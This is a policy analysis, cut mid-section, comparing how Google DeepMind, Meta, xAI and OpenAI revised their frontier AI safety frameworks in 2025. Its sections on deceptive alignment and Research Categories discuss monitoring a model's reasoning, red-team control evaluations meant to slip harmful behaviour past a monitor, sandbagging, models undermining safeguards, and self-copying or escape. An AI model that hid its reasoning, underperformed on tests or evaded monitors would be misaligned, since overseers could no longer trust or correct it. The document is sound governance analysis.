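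One could object that Anthropic weakened its security requirement because it could not meet it. While preparing for ASL-3, the company may have found that it had promised more in the old footnote than it could demonstrate. It may equally have found, as it explained in the changelog, that the promise had little to do with the real threats. The published texts are consistent with both accounts. Anthropic followed its own rule for amendments and explained the change publicly, so it kept to the letter of the Seoul pledge. But a commitment made in advance is most useful when it becomes inconvenient to keep. Because of the change, Anthropic never had to show that its ASL-3 security would stop an employee who could reach the weights.

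## February 2025: Google DeepMind's second framework and the first ones from other companies

When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it had not yet decided which safeguards a model would need at each Critical Capability Level (CCL). It filled much of that gap on 4 February 2025 with version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The company's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), lists three main changes: recommended security levels for the CCLs, a single procedure for deployment safeguards, and a first approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model hides its aims and deliberately undermines human control. These all added to the framework, but the company also made unannounced changes, several of which loosened it.

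### Two thresholds out, two in

Google DeepMind reworded five of its seven CCLs, dropped the other two and added two new ones. The last column of the table gives the level of security Google DeepMind recommends for a model's weights, on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. On this scale, SL2 should stop professional but opportunistic attackers, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most operations by leading state hackers.

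| Danger | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Security in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining models | Acquires resources and runs copies of itself on rented hardware | No CCL | None listed |
| Weapons, with little expertise or money | Helps a non-expert develop known biological threats | Helps a low-resourced actor cause mass casualties by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means | SL2 |
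| Weapons, in expert hands | Helps someone with a PhD or more develop new biological threats | No CCL | None listed |
| Attacks on poorly defended organisations | Automates them fully | Cuts their cost drastically, for example through full automation | SL2 |
| High-impact cyberattacks | Lets an amateur carry them out | Cuts their cost at least tenfold | SL2 |
| Faster AI research | For example, triples the pace of algorithmic progress | For example, doubles the pace of AI progress | SL3 |
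| Fully automated AI research | At a fraction of the cost of human labour | At a competitive cost | SL4, for the whole field |
| Deceptive alignment | No CCL | Two levels of instrumental reasoning | None listed |

Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that it had removed the autonomy threshold because the new part on deceptive alignment covers most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its analysis suggested that a self-sustaining model would need no special deployment safeguards and that SL2 security would be enough. But the new part concerns models that could evade oversight, while the old threshold concerned models that could earn money and pay for their own servers. A criminal might find a self-sustaining model useful even if it is bad at evading oversight, and version 2.0 has no threshold for such a model. Anthropic had made a similar change four months earlier but kept a checkpoint that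 requires further testing.

Google DeepMind extended its biological weapons threshold to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it had listed in 2024 as candidates for inclusion. It also dropped its threshold for experts, without giving a reason in the framework or the announcement. In version 1.0 it had justified that threshold by pointing out that a very small number of biological agents could do exceptional harm, and that an expert might discover another as harmful. The remaining threshold covers "low-resourced actors", which may include a scientist working alone with little money but not a well-funded team. Eight weeks later Anthropic moved in the opposite direction by adding CBRN-4, its threshold for helping state weapons programmes.

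For cyberattacks, the company switched from asking who could carry out an attack to asking how much cheaper AI would make it. A tenfold reduction in cost is easier to estimate than whether an amateur could now disrupt a power grid. The company measures the reduction against the cost of an attack using the AI tools available in 2024, so later releases by rivals do not change the baseline. For weapons, the baseline is no generative AI at all, which makes that threshold easier to reach.

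The new threshold for AI research is about as high as the old one. The old threshold was a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress, while the new one is a twofold speed-up in AI progress as a whole, which also depends on how much computing power companies use. Anthropic's October 2024 estimates of yearly growth (4.2-fold from computation, 2.8-fold from algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training) allow a rough conversion. If algorithms alone improved three times as fast, a year would bring an increase of 4.2 × 2.8³ × 3, or about 277-fold, which is 1.6 years of progress at the old pace. If the improvements after training also came three times as fast, it would be 2.2 years.

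### Weaker security than version 1.0 implied

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set out the company's own five security levels, numbered 0 to 4, with concrete measures for each. At level 3, for example, developers could reach a model only from hardened workstations with extra logging. Version 2.0 replaced these levels with RAND's. The company committed only to the principles behind RAND's levels, because it expected the concrete measures to change as research advanced.

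The new recommendations are lower than they look. In 2024, the company roughly equated its level 1 with RAND's level 3. The SL2 that it now recommends for weapons and cyberattacks would therefore fall below level 1, the first step above ordinary industry practice (level 0). The comparison is imprecise because the company used a RAND working paper for the conversion and RAND's later report for version 2.0. It also had not promised level 1 for any particular CCL. The company advertised "stronger security protocols" in its announcement, but that description fits the thresholds for AI research much better than the other three.

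In its recommendation for the weapons threshold, Google DeepMind reasoned that people with few resources would gain most from a model at that level but were unlikely to be able to steal one. In its recommendation for cyberattacks, the company thought defenders might improve as well, and it weighed the uncertain harm of a theft against the harm tighter security could do to innovation.

The argument about weapons assumes that whoever steals the weights will also carry out the attack. But a capable group could steal the weights and publish them, and Google DeepMind wrote that a leak at this threshold could be highly damaging. Anthropic made a similar argument three months later when it excluded many of its employees from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. Even after that change, Anthropic's standard for a comparable weapons threshold was more demanding than SL2, since it covered criminal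 groups as well as opportunistic attackers.

Google DeepMind now had a minimum for each misuse CCL, which outsiders could criticise.

### A safety case before general release

The first version had four levels of deployment safeguards, from ordinary filters to safeguards that would prevent anyone from reaching the dangerous capability. Google DeepMind described the top level as an open research problem. The procedure in version 2.0 is based on the second-highest level and applies to every model that reaches a CCL for misuse.

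Developers first build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering out misuse, and test how well they work. They then write a safety case to show that the company has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. The company makes the model generally available only if a corporate governance body reviews the safety case and finds it adequate. After release, the company continues to attack its own safeguards and revises the safety case when it learns more.

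The firmest promise in version 2.0 is that every misuse critical capability level (CCL) now requires a safety case. Google DeepMind had previously described safety cases without saying which CCLs would require one. But it dropped a requirement to set a target for the number of incidents in advance and show before deployment that the safeguards met it. It also dropped a passage on monitoring and logging large deployments inside the company, so the procedure now barely addresses misuse by staff.

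The promise also applies only to general availability, which Google DeepMind defined as public deployment "intended for production use" without significant restrictions on users or uses. The company could apparently offer a dangerous model as an experimental preview, sell it to selected customers or use it internally before anyone had approved the safety case. Under version 1.0, by contrast, models that reached a CCL would not be deployed at all without appropriate safeguards.

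### Watching a model's reasoning

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework mentioned misaligned AI only as a possible future topic. Version 2.0 added two thresholds for what the company calls instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches the first level when it understands enough about where it is running, and is good enough at getting around basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs.

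The safeguard at the first level is an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs that the model is working against its overseers. In an interview with Semafor, Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, compared such reasoning to an exam in which students have to explain their thinking. The method works only as long as a model writes down the reasoning it actually uses. The company did not expect monitoring to be enough forever, and for the second level it had no safeguard and listed only future research.

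It did describe how a developer could justify relying on the monitor. The developer would write a safety case that assumed the model was trying to undermine control, then run control evaluations, in which a red team tries to get harmful behaviour past the monitor. If the monitor failed, the model would count as having reached the second level. The threshold therefore depends on the quality of the monitor as well as the model's ability, so a company's model would reach it sooner if the monitor were poor.

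The section on deceptive alignment widened the framework more than any other change. When METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in March 2025, it listed deceptive alignment by name only for Google DeepMind, although xAI and the South Korean company Naver covered loss of control in general. But Google DeepMind called the section exploratory, and much of it is advice about what AI developers should do. The company also planned to use the monitor only in high-stakes deployments where the model posed a significant risk to human control. In version 3.0, it broadened the subject from deception to misaligned agents that become difficult to control.

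### The missing schedule and the softer verbs

Google DeepMind dropped its fixed testing schedule in version 2.0. In 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It also designed the margin of its warning tests around those intervals, so that the tests would flag a model before it was one interval away from a CCL. In version 2.0 it "intends" to test its most powerful models "regularly", and to test any other model that might show an exceptional jump in ability.

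Google DeepMind kept the idea of a margin, with tests that should still raise an alert if a model might reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next round of testing. But readers no longer know when that round will be, so they cannot tell how large the margin has to be or whether a test is overdue.

There was a plausible reason to change the schedule. Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that a different type of capability was emerging from models that improve their answers by using more computation when someone asks a question. A company that counts only training computation could miss such an improvement. This supports using a different trigger, but hardly supports having no fixed trigger. Google DeepMind did not give this as its reason for dropping the schedule.

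| Matter | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Aiming" to test at fixed intervals | "Intends" to test "regularly" |
| Safeguards not ready in time | "Would" pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model below the CCL | Plan "may" include a pause |
| Security of weights | Measures that "may" apply, with no level for each CCL | "Recommends" a level for each misuse CCL |
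| Safety case | One option among several | General release "only after" approval |
| Approval of response plans | No body named | Corporate bodies "will" review and approve |
| Informing governments | "Exploring" policies on alerts | "Aims" to share information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

The commitment to pause changed most. Version 1.0 required Google DeepMind to stop or find another way to keep a model from reaching a CCL without the right security, while version 2.0 required only a response plan, which might or might not include a pause. The new version did name internal councils that could approve such plans, including the company's AGI Safety Council, but it still named nobody who had to approve changes to the framework itself.

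At Seoul, Google had promised to publicly explain changes in its approach and the reasons for them. It did so for the autonomy threshold and the deployment procedure. It gave no reasons in either document for the missing schedule, the expert weapons threshold or the weaker wording on pauses.

### Safeguards that depend on other companies

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also added the condition that its own adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It wrote that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless everyone applies them. It repeated the point about security, describing SL4, the security level for fully automated AI research, as something that the field as a whole must take on.

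The company called this a collective-action problem, and the argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to the theft of model weights. If five companies have models that can automate AI research and one of them loses its weights, the thief gets nearly everything that the other four were protecting. But if only one company has such a model, its security protects everyone, whatever its rivals do. The argument is even weaker for testing, since a company learns what its own model can do even if nobody else tests. Google DeepMind referred to "certain mitigations" at the start of the passage but to the framework's protocols at the end, and those include its tests.

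A second provision lets the company adjust the recommended security levels if, for example, a model has few capabilities that widely available models lack, and nobody has shown that those models added to severe risks. The company may also adjust the levels if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. Google DeepMind could rely on a rival's model that had been widely available for only a few weeks, and the absence of proven harm over so short a time is weak evidence that the model is safe.

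Google DeepMind adopted none of the steps, such as warning the authorities, that METR had attached to its own exception for reckless rivals in 2023. Google DeepMind's condition also has no trigger that outsiders could check, such as a particular release by a competitor. OpenAI's clause on competitors followed in April and was more specific.

### Harms that are new and sudden

Several companies published their first frameworks around the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February. These did more to spread a common structure than to make it stricter. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in March, nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting deployment and seven had conditions for halting development. Microsoft's had all three. Amazon's had conditions for halting deployment but not development. The counts don't measure how strong each element is. METR credited Google DeepMind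 with both kinds of halting condition, although the company said only that its plan "may" include a pause, and with a rule on test timing, although the rule was only to test "regularly".

Meta's framework had the most influence on how others chose which risks to cover. It was also notable because Meta openly publishes the weights of many of its models, so it cannot withdraw a release it regrets. Meta (2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out how someone could bring them about with a model, and then tests whether the model has the abilities involved. An outcome belongs in the framework only if it meets four criteria:

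- It is plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a path to it and simulate at least part of that path.
- It is catastrophic, with devastating and potentially irreversible effects on a large scale.
- It is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about with existing tools at that scale, with those actors or at that cost.
- It is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

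The "net new" test focuses on the dangers that a company's models would add. If criminals can already do something just as easily without AI, withholding a model will not stop them. But Meta measures new dangers against existing tools, which keep changing. If another company released a model that let a small, unskilled group make a known chemical weapon, Meta could argue that this outcome was no longer new. Meta said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria. In its experiments on how much a model helps, it also lets the comparison group use existing AI models. Anthropic kept its weapons baseline from shifting by fixing it at the online resources available in 2023.

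The "instantaneous or irremediable" test leaves out harms that build up slowly and that society could still correct. That suits a framework whose main tool is a decision before release, since courts, regulators and later updates can deal with slower problems. But a slow harm can also be very large, and people may notice it only when it has become hard to reverse. The test probably excludes political manipulation through persuasive chatbots, for example. Meta didn't apply the test very strictly. One of the outcomes in its framework is widespread economic damage from automated scams, which would build up over months and which banks and police could act against.

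In April 2025, OpenAI included tests similar to these two among its five criteria for choosing risk categories. In June, the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, used nearly the same language in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which refers to harms that could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible."

Meta sorted models into three risk levels. It would release moderate-risk models, withhold high-risk ones, and stop developing critical-risk ones. A model was high risk if it gave significant help towards one of Meta's threat scenarios. It was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, which Meta defined as meaning that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Under this definition, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that its own was not critical because the other's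 existed.

Meta could also move a model down from the critical group to high risk. It would first pause development and look for other obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, such as a further laboratory step that the model could not help with, it would add that step to the framework as a new scenario and reassess the model. A threshold that the company redraws after a model has crossed it offers little protection against wishful thinking, although the model may really be less dangerous than Meta first thought. For models in the critical group, Meta promised protection against theft only as far as it was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It did not attach this qualification to the high-risk group.

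The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release a refreshing concession, but found concerning omissions and ambiguities. The advocacy group also pointed out that Meta had not acted entirely by choice, since it had made a commitment at Seoul. Meta's framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and treated automated AI research as something that might worsen those risks. Meta added loss of control only in the framework's successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

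### Who missed the Paris deadline

The companies had nine months to publish a framework, and many did not. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories a week after the summit. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole pledge and gave six of them an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had published something, and the French company Mistral AI, which had not. The Midas Project also found all the companies' thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

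METR's tracker records only whether a company has published a framework, so its results look better. Four more companies had joined the pledge after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve had published by March. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six still had not published a framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. The number of published frameworks did not change between March and December, so companies that missed the deadline evidently came under little pressure to catch up.

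xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the date with a draft. The draft of 10 February by xAI (2025) covered only future models "not currently in development", so it did not apply to any version of the Grok chatbot that people could use. Where thresholds should have stood, xAI put "X%" and an example. On a test of practical virology, the example was 15 percent, when the best language models already scored 35.4 percent and expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent. xAI intended these as limits on the performance of a model with its safeguards in place. On that reading, a capable model could pass if it refused enough of the questions.

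xAI promised an updated version within three months. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported that The Midas Project had noticed the 10 May deadline had passed without one. xAI published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late (xAI, 2025).

By then xAI had real thresholds, but only two. Before xAI deploys a model, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half of the time on a public test that pressures models to lie. xAI wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and uses them internally, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Because the limit on those answers is an average, a model could meet it while answering the few most dangerous questions. xAI turned the draft's example limit on dishonesty into a rule but dropped the example limits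 on public biology and cybersecurity tests. It planned to add more thresholds.

xAI tightened some things. The final framework applied to its current models, and the company described filters that it was already using to block help with particular steps towards biological and chemical weapons. It also wrote that it had put security standards in place, where in February it had only intended to.

In August, xAI loosened the draft's rules for emergencies. In the draft, it had written that it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent catastrophe, and would shut a system down if leaving it running made such a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. It now wrote that it "may" do these things, and that it would contact the authorities if it decided this was warranted. It also widened the group of trusted users who could get answers to dangerous questions,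 adding large enterprise customers under contract to the draft's example of safety auditors.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can follow its framework and still tell the public very little about a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after publishing version 2.0 of its framework, and called it its most capable model. It did not publish an account of the safety tests at the time. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, contrasted this with three earlier commitments. In 2023 Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release that advanced the state of the art, and had accepted a G7 code of conduct with similar provisions. At Seoul it had promised to be transparent about how it carried out its safety commitments.

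Google first replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the company had published no model card because the release was "experimental". A model card is a developer's description of a model and its testing.

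Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, Google wrote that it would publish a detailed report once per model family, after making the models generally available, and that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was coming soon. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who called the documentation "meager" and thought that Google either had not finished testing or had a new policy of withholding the results until full release. A Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

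On 28 April Google added 17 pages of test results. TIME reported that Google had found significant improvements in areas including hacking, but none that it considered dangerous yet. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them. It published the results more than a month after the public could use the model, but it could have finished the tests long before then, so the publication date is not enough to answer Bankston's question.

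In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of a breach of trust. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outsiders, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had tested its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, TIME found that the institute did not have access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, so it could not have influenced the decision to release the model.

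The case that Google broke its Seoul pledge is stronger on outside testing than on timing. The pledge sets no date for publishing results, and even PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of the first commitment by publishing late. PauseAI did accuse Google of an explicit violation for refusing to tell reporters whether governments had taken part in the tests, because Google had promised to explain how outsiders are involved. Google answered that question in August, five months after the release. Other companies had similar lapses in the first half of 2025. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before the tool's safety report, and Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's.

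None of this breached version 2.0. Google DeepMind had not promised in its framework to publish test results, and it required a safety case only for models that had reached a CCL. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached one, the company could have argued that an experimental release was not general availability and so did not need an approved safety case. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. Google DeepMind could close this gap by adopting that definition in its framework.

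## OpenAI's 2025 framework: persuasion dropped and thresholds redrawn

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025, the first change since the beta of December 2023. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, OpenAI had already rated the model Medium in all four Tracked Categories. It also warned that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would raise their rating to High. A change to a threshold in April could therefore affect OpenAI's obligations within months.

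### Three categories to track and five to study

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved several other dangers into a new group of Research Categories, which the company studies without setting thresholds, and dropped persuasion altogether.

| Danger | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
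| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, in the same category | Research Category |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| Models that do AI research | Tracked, under model autonomy | Tracked, as AI Self-improvement |
| Models that survive and copy themselves | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research Category |
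| Models that act alone over long periods | Tracked, under model autonomy | Research Category |
| Sandbagging (hiding abilities in tests) | Not named | Research Category |
| Models that undermine their safeguards | Not named, though OpenAI tested for deception under persuasion | Research Category |
| Dangers nobody has identified yet | A standing search for "unknown unknowns" | No separate search |

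For each Research Category, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, develop tests, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. It also lists "potential responses". If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI would find a way to draw out its real ability or assume a cautious upper bound. If a model can survive and copy itself, the listed response is to make that danger a Tracked Category, which means OpenAI would begin writing a threshold for it only after a model had that ability.

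Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are real additions, because the beta had only one sentence on whether models are aligned with their developers' intentions. The other three Research Categories cover dangers that OpenAI already tracked and now treats less strictly. Reviewing the framework in the newsletter ailabwatch, Stein-Perlman approved of the new group but doubted that OpenAI had a plan for models that undermine its safeguards. He also could not tell whether or when the company would test for these abilities.

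OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and building a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. Its earlier tests support giving these weapons a low priority. When OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 model, nine specialists held 42 conversations with a version that had not been trained to refuse. After further review, they rated 32 of the conversations Low and 10 Medium. But OpenAI used no classified information, so it could not assess some steps in building a weapon.

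In the beta, OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned a team to look for unknown dangers and argue for new categories in monthly reports, which also went to the board. Version 2 has a general risk assessment and a review of the framework at least once a year, but no ongoing search for unknown dangers. ailabwatch welcomed the deletion because the process "never made sense" and OpenAI had ignored it. However, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it can trace how the harm would occur, which is impossible for a danger nobody has thought of.

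### How OpenAI had graded persuasion

The beta framework graded persuasion by comparing a model's ability with people's. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce persuasive content up to its own skill level with almost none.

| Level | As persuasive as | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible |
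| Medium | A typical newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Cheap help for scams, biased journalism and political campaigns |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

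OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion in December 2024, and gave the same rating to the three other models it assessed by the end of February 2025, o3-mini, Deep Research and GPT-4.5. It based these ratings on several experiments. One used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Human evaluators made 3,000 evaluations, rating the persuasiveness of replies by models and forum users from 1 to 5. OpenAI found that a random reply from o1 had roughly an 80 to 90 percent chance of being rated more persuasive than a random human reply. It would have treated a result above 95 percent as clearly superhuman.

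Another experiment simulated a fraud. One model played a con artist, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played someone who had just received $100. Over 1,000 conversations, o1 obtained a payment 27 percent of the time and Deep Research 36 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported 57 percent for GPT-4.5, which had developed a strategy of asking for only two or three dollars. As a result, it collected less money overall than Deep Research, which obtained 21 percent of the total. In a third experiment, a model had to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing the word. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72 percent of the time and Deep Research 24 percent.

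These experiments are weak evidence about the danger OpenAI had described. In the two games, the target was another language model. In the Reddit experiment, evaluators judged how persuasive the replies were, but OpenAI did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind. Nothing in the tests resembles a "country-wide change agent", so it is hard to see how they could have shown that a model had reached the High level.

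OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this problem in February 2025, when it wrote that it was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, distribute it and present it over time. The influence operations it had detected often involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a test of a single forum reply cannot measure. OpenAI also argued that Deep Research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion, but a later product could be faster and cheaper.

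Some evidence suggests that chatbots can change people's beliefs. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, mention research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots were effective at getting people to question conspiracy theories. This ability can do good as well as harm, which makes it harder to set a threshold for it than for help with making a weapon.

### Persuasion against the five criteria

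OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** It can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
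4. **Net new.** As in Meta's test, the outcome must be out of reach with existing tools, but OpenAI leaves frontier AI out of the comparison and gives the tools of 2021 as an example.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** As in Meta's test, people must feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one. Persuasion probably meets the first criterion, since the beta described how a persuasive model could affect elections or extract secrets, although the path from those harms to thousands of deaths is longer. It also meets the fourth at the upper levels, because nobody before AI could reproduce a demagogue's skill at almost no cost, and no human can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

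Persuasion fits the measurability criterion less well, given the weaknesses of OpenAI's own tests. An anonymous AI safety researcher also told Goldman and Kahn that the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of weapons or cyberattacks, and that it was reasonable to address it through OpenAI's terms of service. But OpenAI cannot properly test for nuclear risks either, and it made those a Research Category. It could have done the same with persuasion if measurement was the obstacle.

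Of its criteria, OpenAI stressed severity. It wrote that the framework is for risks that meet its specific definition of severe harm, which is based on casualties and financial losses. A manipulated election might not directly cause either, and the loss of a functioning democracy doesn't count by itself. The exclusion of persuasion therefore follows largely from how OpenAI chose to define harm.

Whether persuasion meets the fifth criterion depends largely on how persuasive the model is. At Medium, the harm usually builds up slowly, and people can answer bad arguments, expose a campaign or ban the accounts behind it. A much more persuasive model could interfere with that correction. It might convince the voters, officials and company staff who would have to recognise the problem that nothing was wrong, or that the model should not be withdrawn. It could even convince its testers that it was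 not especially persuasive. The harm would then be irremediable in practice, even though a remedy existed.

This objection is strong for the beta's Critical level but much weaker for the models OpenAI had in 2025. The Cornell and MIT research is also some reason for optimism, since it suggests that people can be talked out of false beliefs, at least while they have access to an honest chatbot. Still, OpenAI set its thresholds for future models, and it applied the fifth criterion more generously to AI self-improvement, which it justified tracking partly by calling the risk "potentially irremediable". A model that can convince almost anyone to act against their interest surely deserves the same description.

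OpenAI also argued that many problems with persuasion need solutions from society, but that does not explain why OpenAI should stop testing. Pandemics need a response from society too, and OpenAI lists better pandemic preparedness among its responses to Critical biological capabilities, yet it still tracks those capabilities.

OpenAI says it now handles persuasion outside the framework. Its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, rules out manipulating political views, and its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. It also investigates misuse, including influence operations. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry body developing ways to show where content came from, and supports state legislation on the subject. Some of these measures may work better against ordinary propaganda than a threshold would, but none commits OpenAI to measuring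 how persuasive a model is before release or to withholding a model whose persuasiveness exceeds a certain level.

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the narrower scope in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. She said the framework is meant to focus on catastrophic risks and is not the "be-all, end-all" of the company's safety work. Stein-Perlman agreed with the removal, writing in ailabwatch that he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. The beta's persuasion category had also covered deception and social engineering. Version 2 covers only part of this, mainly cases where a model deceives its overseers or tricks people during an attack.

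Others thought the removal was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several think tanks, said persuasion may be existentially dangerous to some people, such as children or those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. For persuasion, OpenAI's results only partly support that worry. Its ratings stayed at Medium throughout the winter, but the success rate in the simulated fraud roughly doubled between o1 and GPT-4.5. Some members of the European Parliament similarly complained that a draft of the EU code made testing for disinformation voluntary.

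OpenAI had good reason to stop treating persuasion like biological weapons, because its tests could not support a threshold. But it gave no convincing reason for leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories, which are meant for capabilities that might cause severe harm and that nobody can yet measure well.

### Where the thresholds moved

Version 2 has two levels in each Tracked Category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. In the table, a higher threshold is a looser one. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

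| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or people with basic training to create any threat | Enables people with basic training to create known threats | Higher |
| Biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all to create a known one, or carries out the whole process itself | The same, without the part about anyone at all | Higher |
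| Cybersecurity, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets, or carries out attacks from a detailed plan | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Probably lower, but vaguer |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises and executes novel attacks from a bare goal | Does so in many hardened critical systems, or devises and executes novel attacks from a bare goal | Lower |
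| AI research, High | Completes a significant step towards self-improvement in real code | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Probably higher |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months | Much higher |
| Replication and escape, Critical | Survives and copies itself in the wild, or steals its own weights | No threshold | Removed |

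#### Biology

OpenAI removed help for experts developing novel threats from the High threshold for biology. In the beta, a model that gave such help would have reached High even if the threat was weak, because OpenAI considered this a leading indicator of catastrophic new threats, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist. In version 2, such a model reaches no threshold unless the threat is highly dangerous, comparable to the worst known biological agents, in which case it reaches Critical. Google DeepMind had dropped its own threshold for helping experts two months earlier.

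The change made little difference to the models OpenAI had at the time. Biosecurity experts worked through 31 scenarios for novel threats with a version of Deep Research that lacked the final safety training. They found it noticeably better than o1 at coming up with ideas, but OpenAI reported that none of its answers were both novel and technically feasible. The company expected its models to reach High by helping novices, and it kept that part of the definition, so the change did not put the biology threshold out of reach just before its models got there.

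The framework also compared the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, much as Anthropic had used a 2023 baseline. ailabwatch found an important ambiguity in the threshold, which could refer to a model that enables 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or one that enables all of them.

The Critical threshold no longer covers a model that lets anyone, even someone without basic training, create a known weapon. Such a model would presumably now count as High, so OpenAI would have to protect it before release but would not have to stop developing it. OpenAI mentioned neither this deletion nor the one about experts in its change log, although it had promised at Seoul to explain changes in its approach publicly.

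#### Cybersecurity

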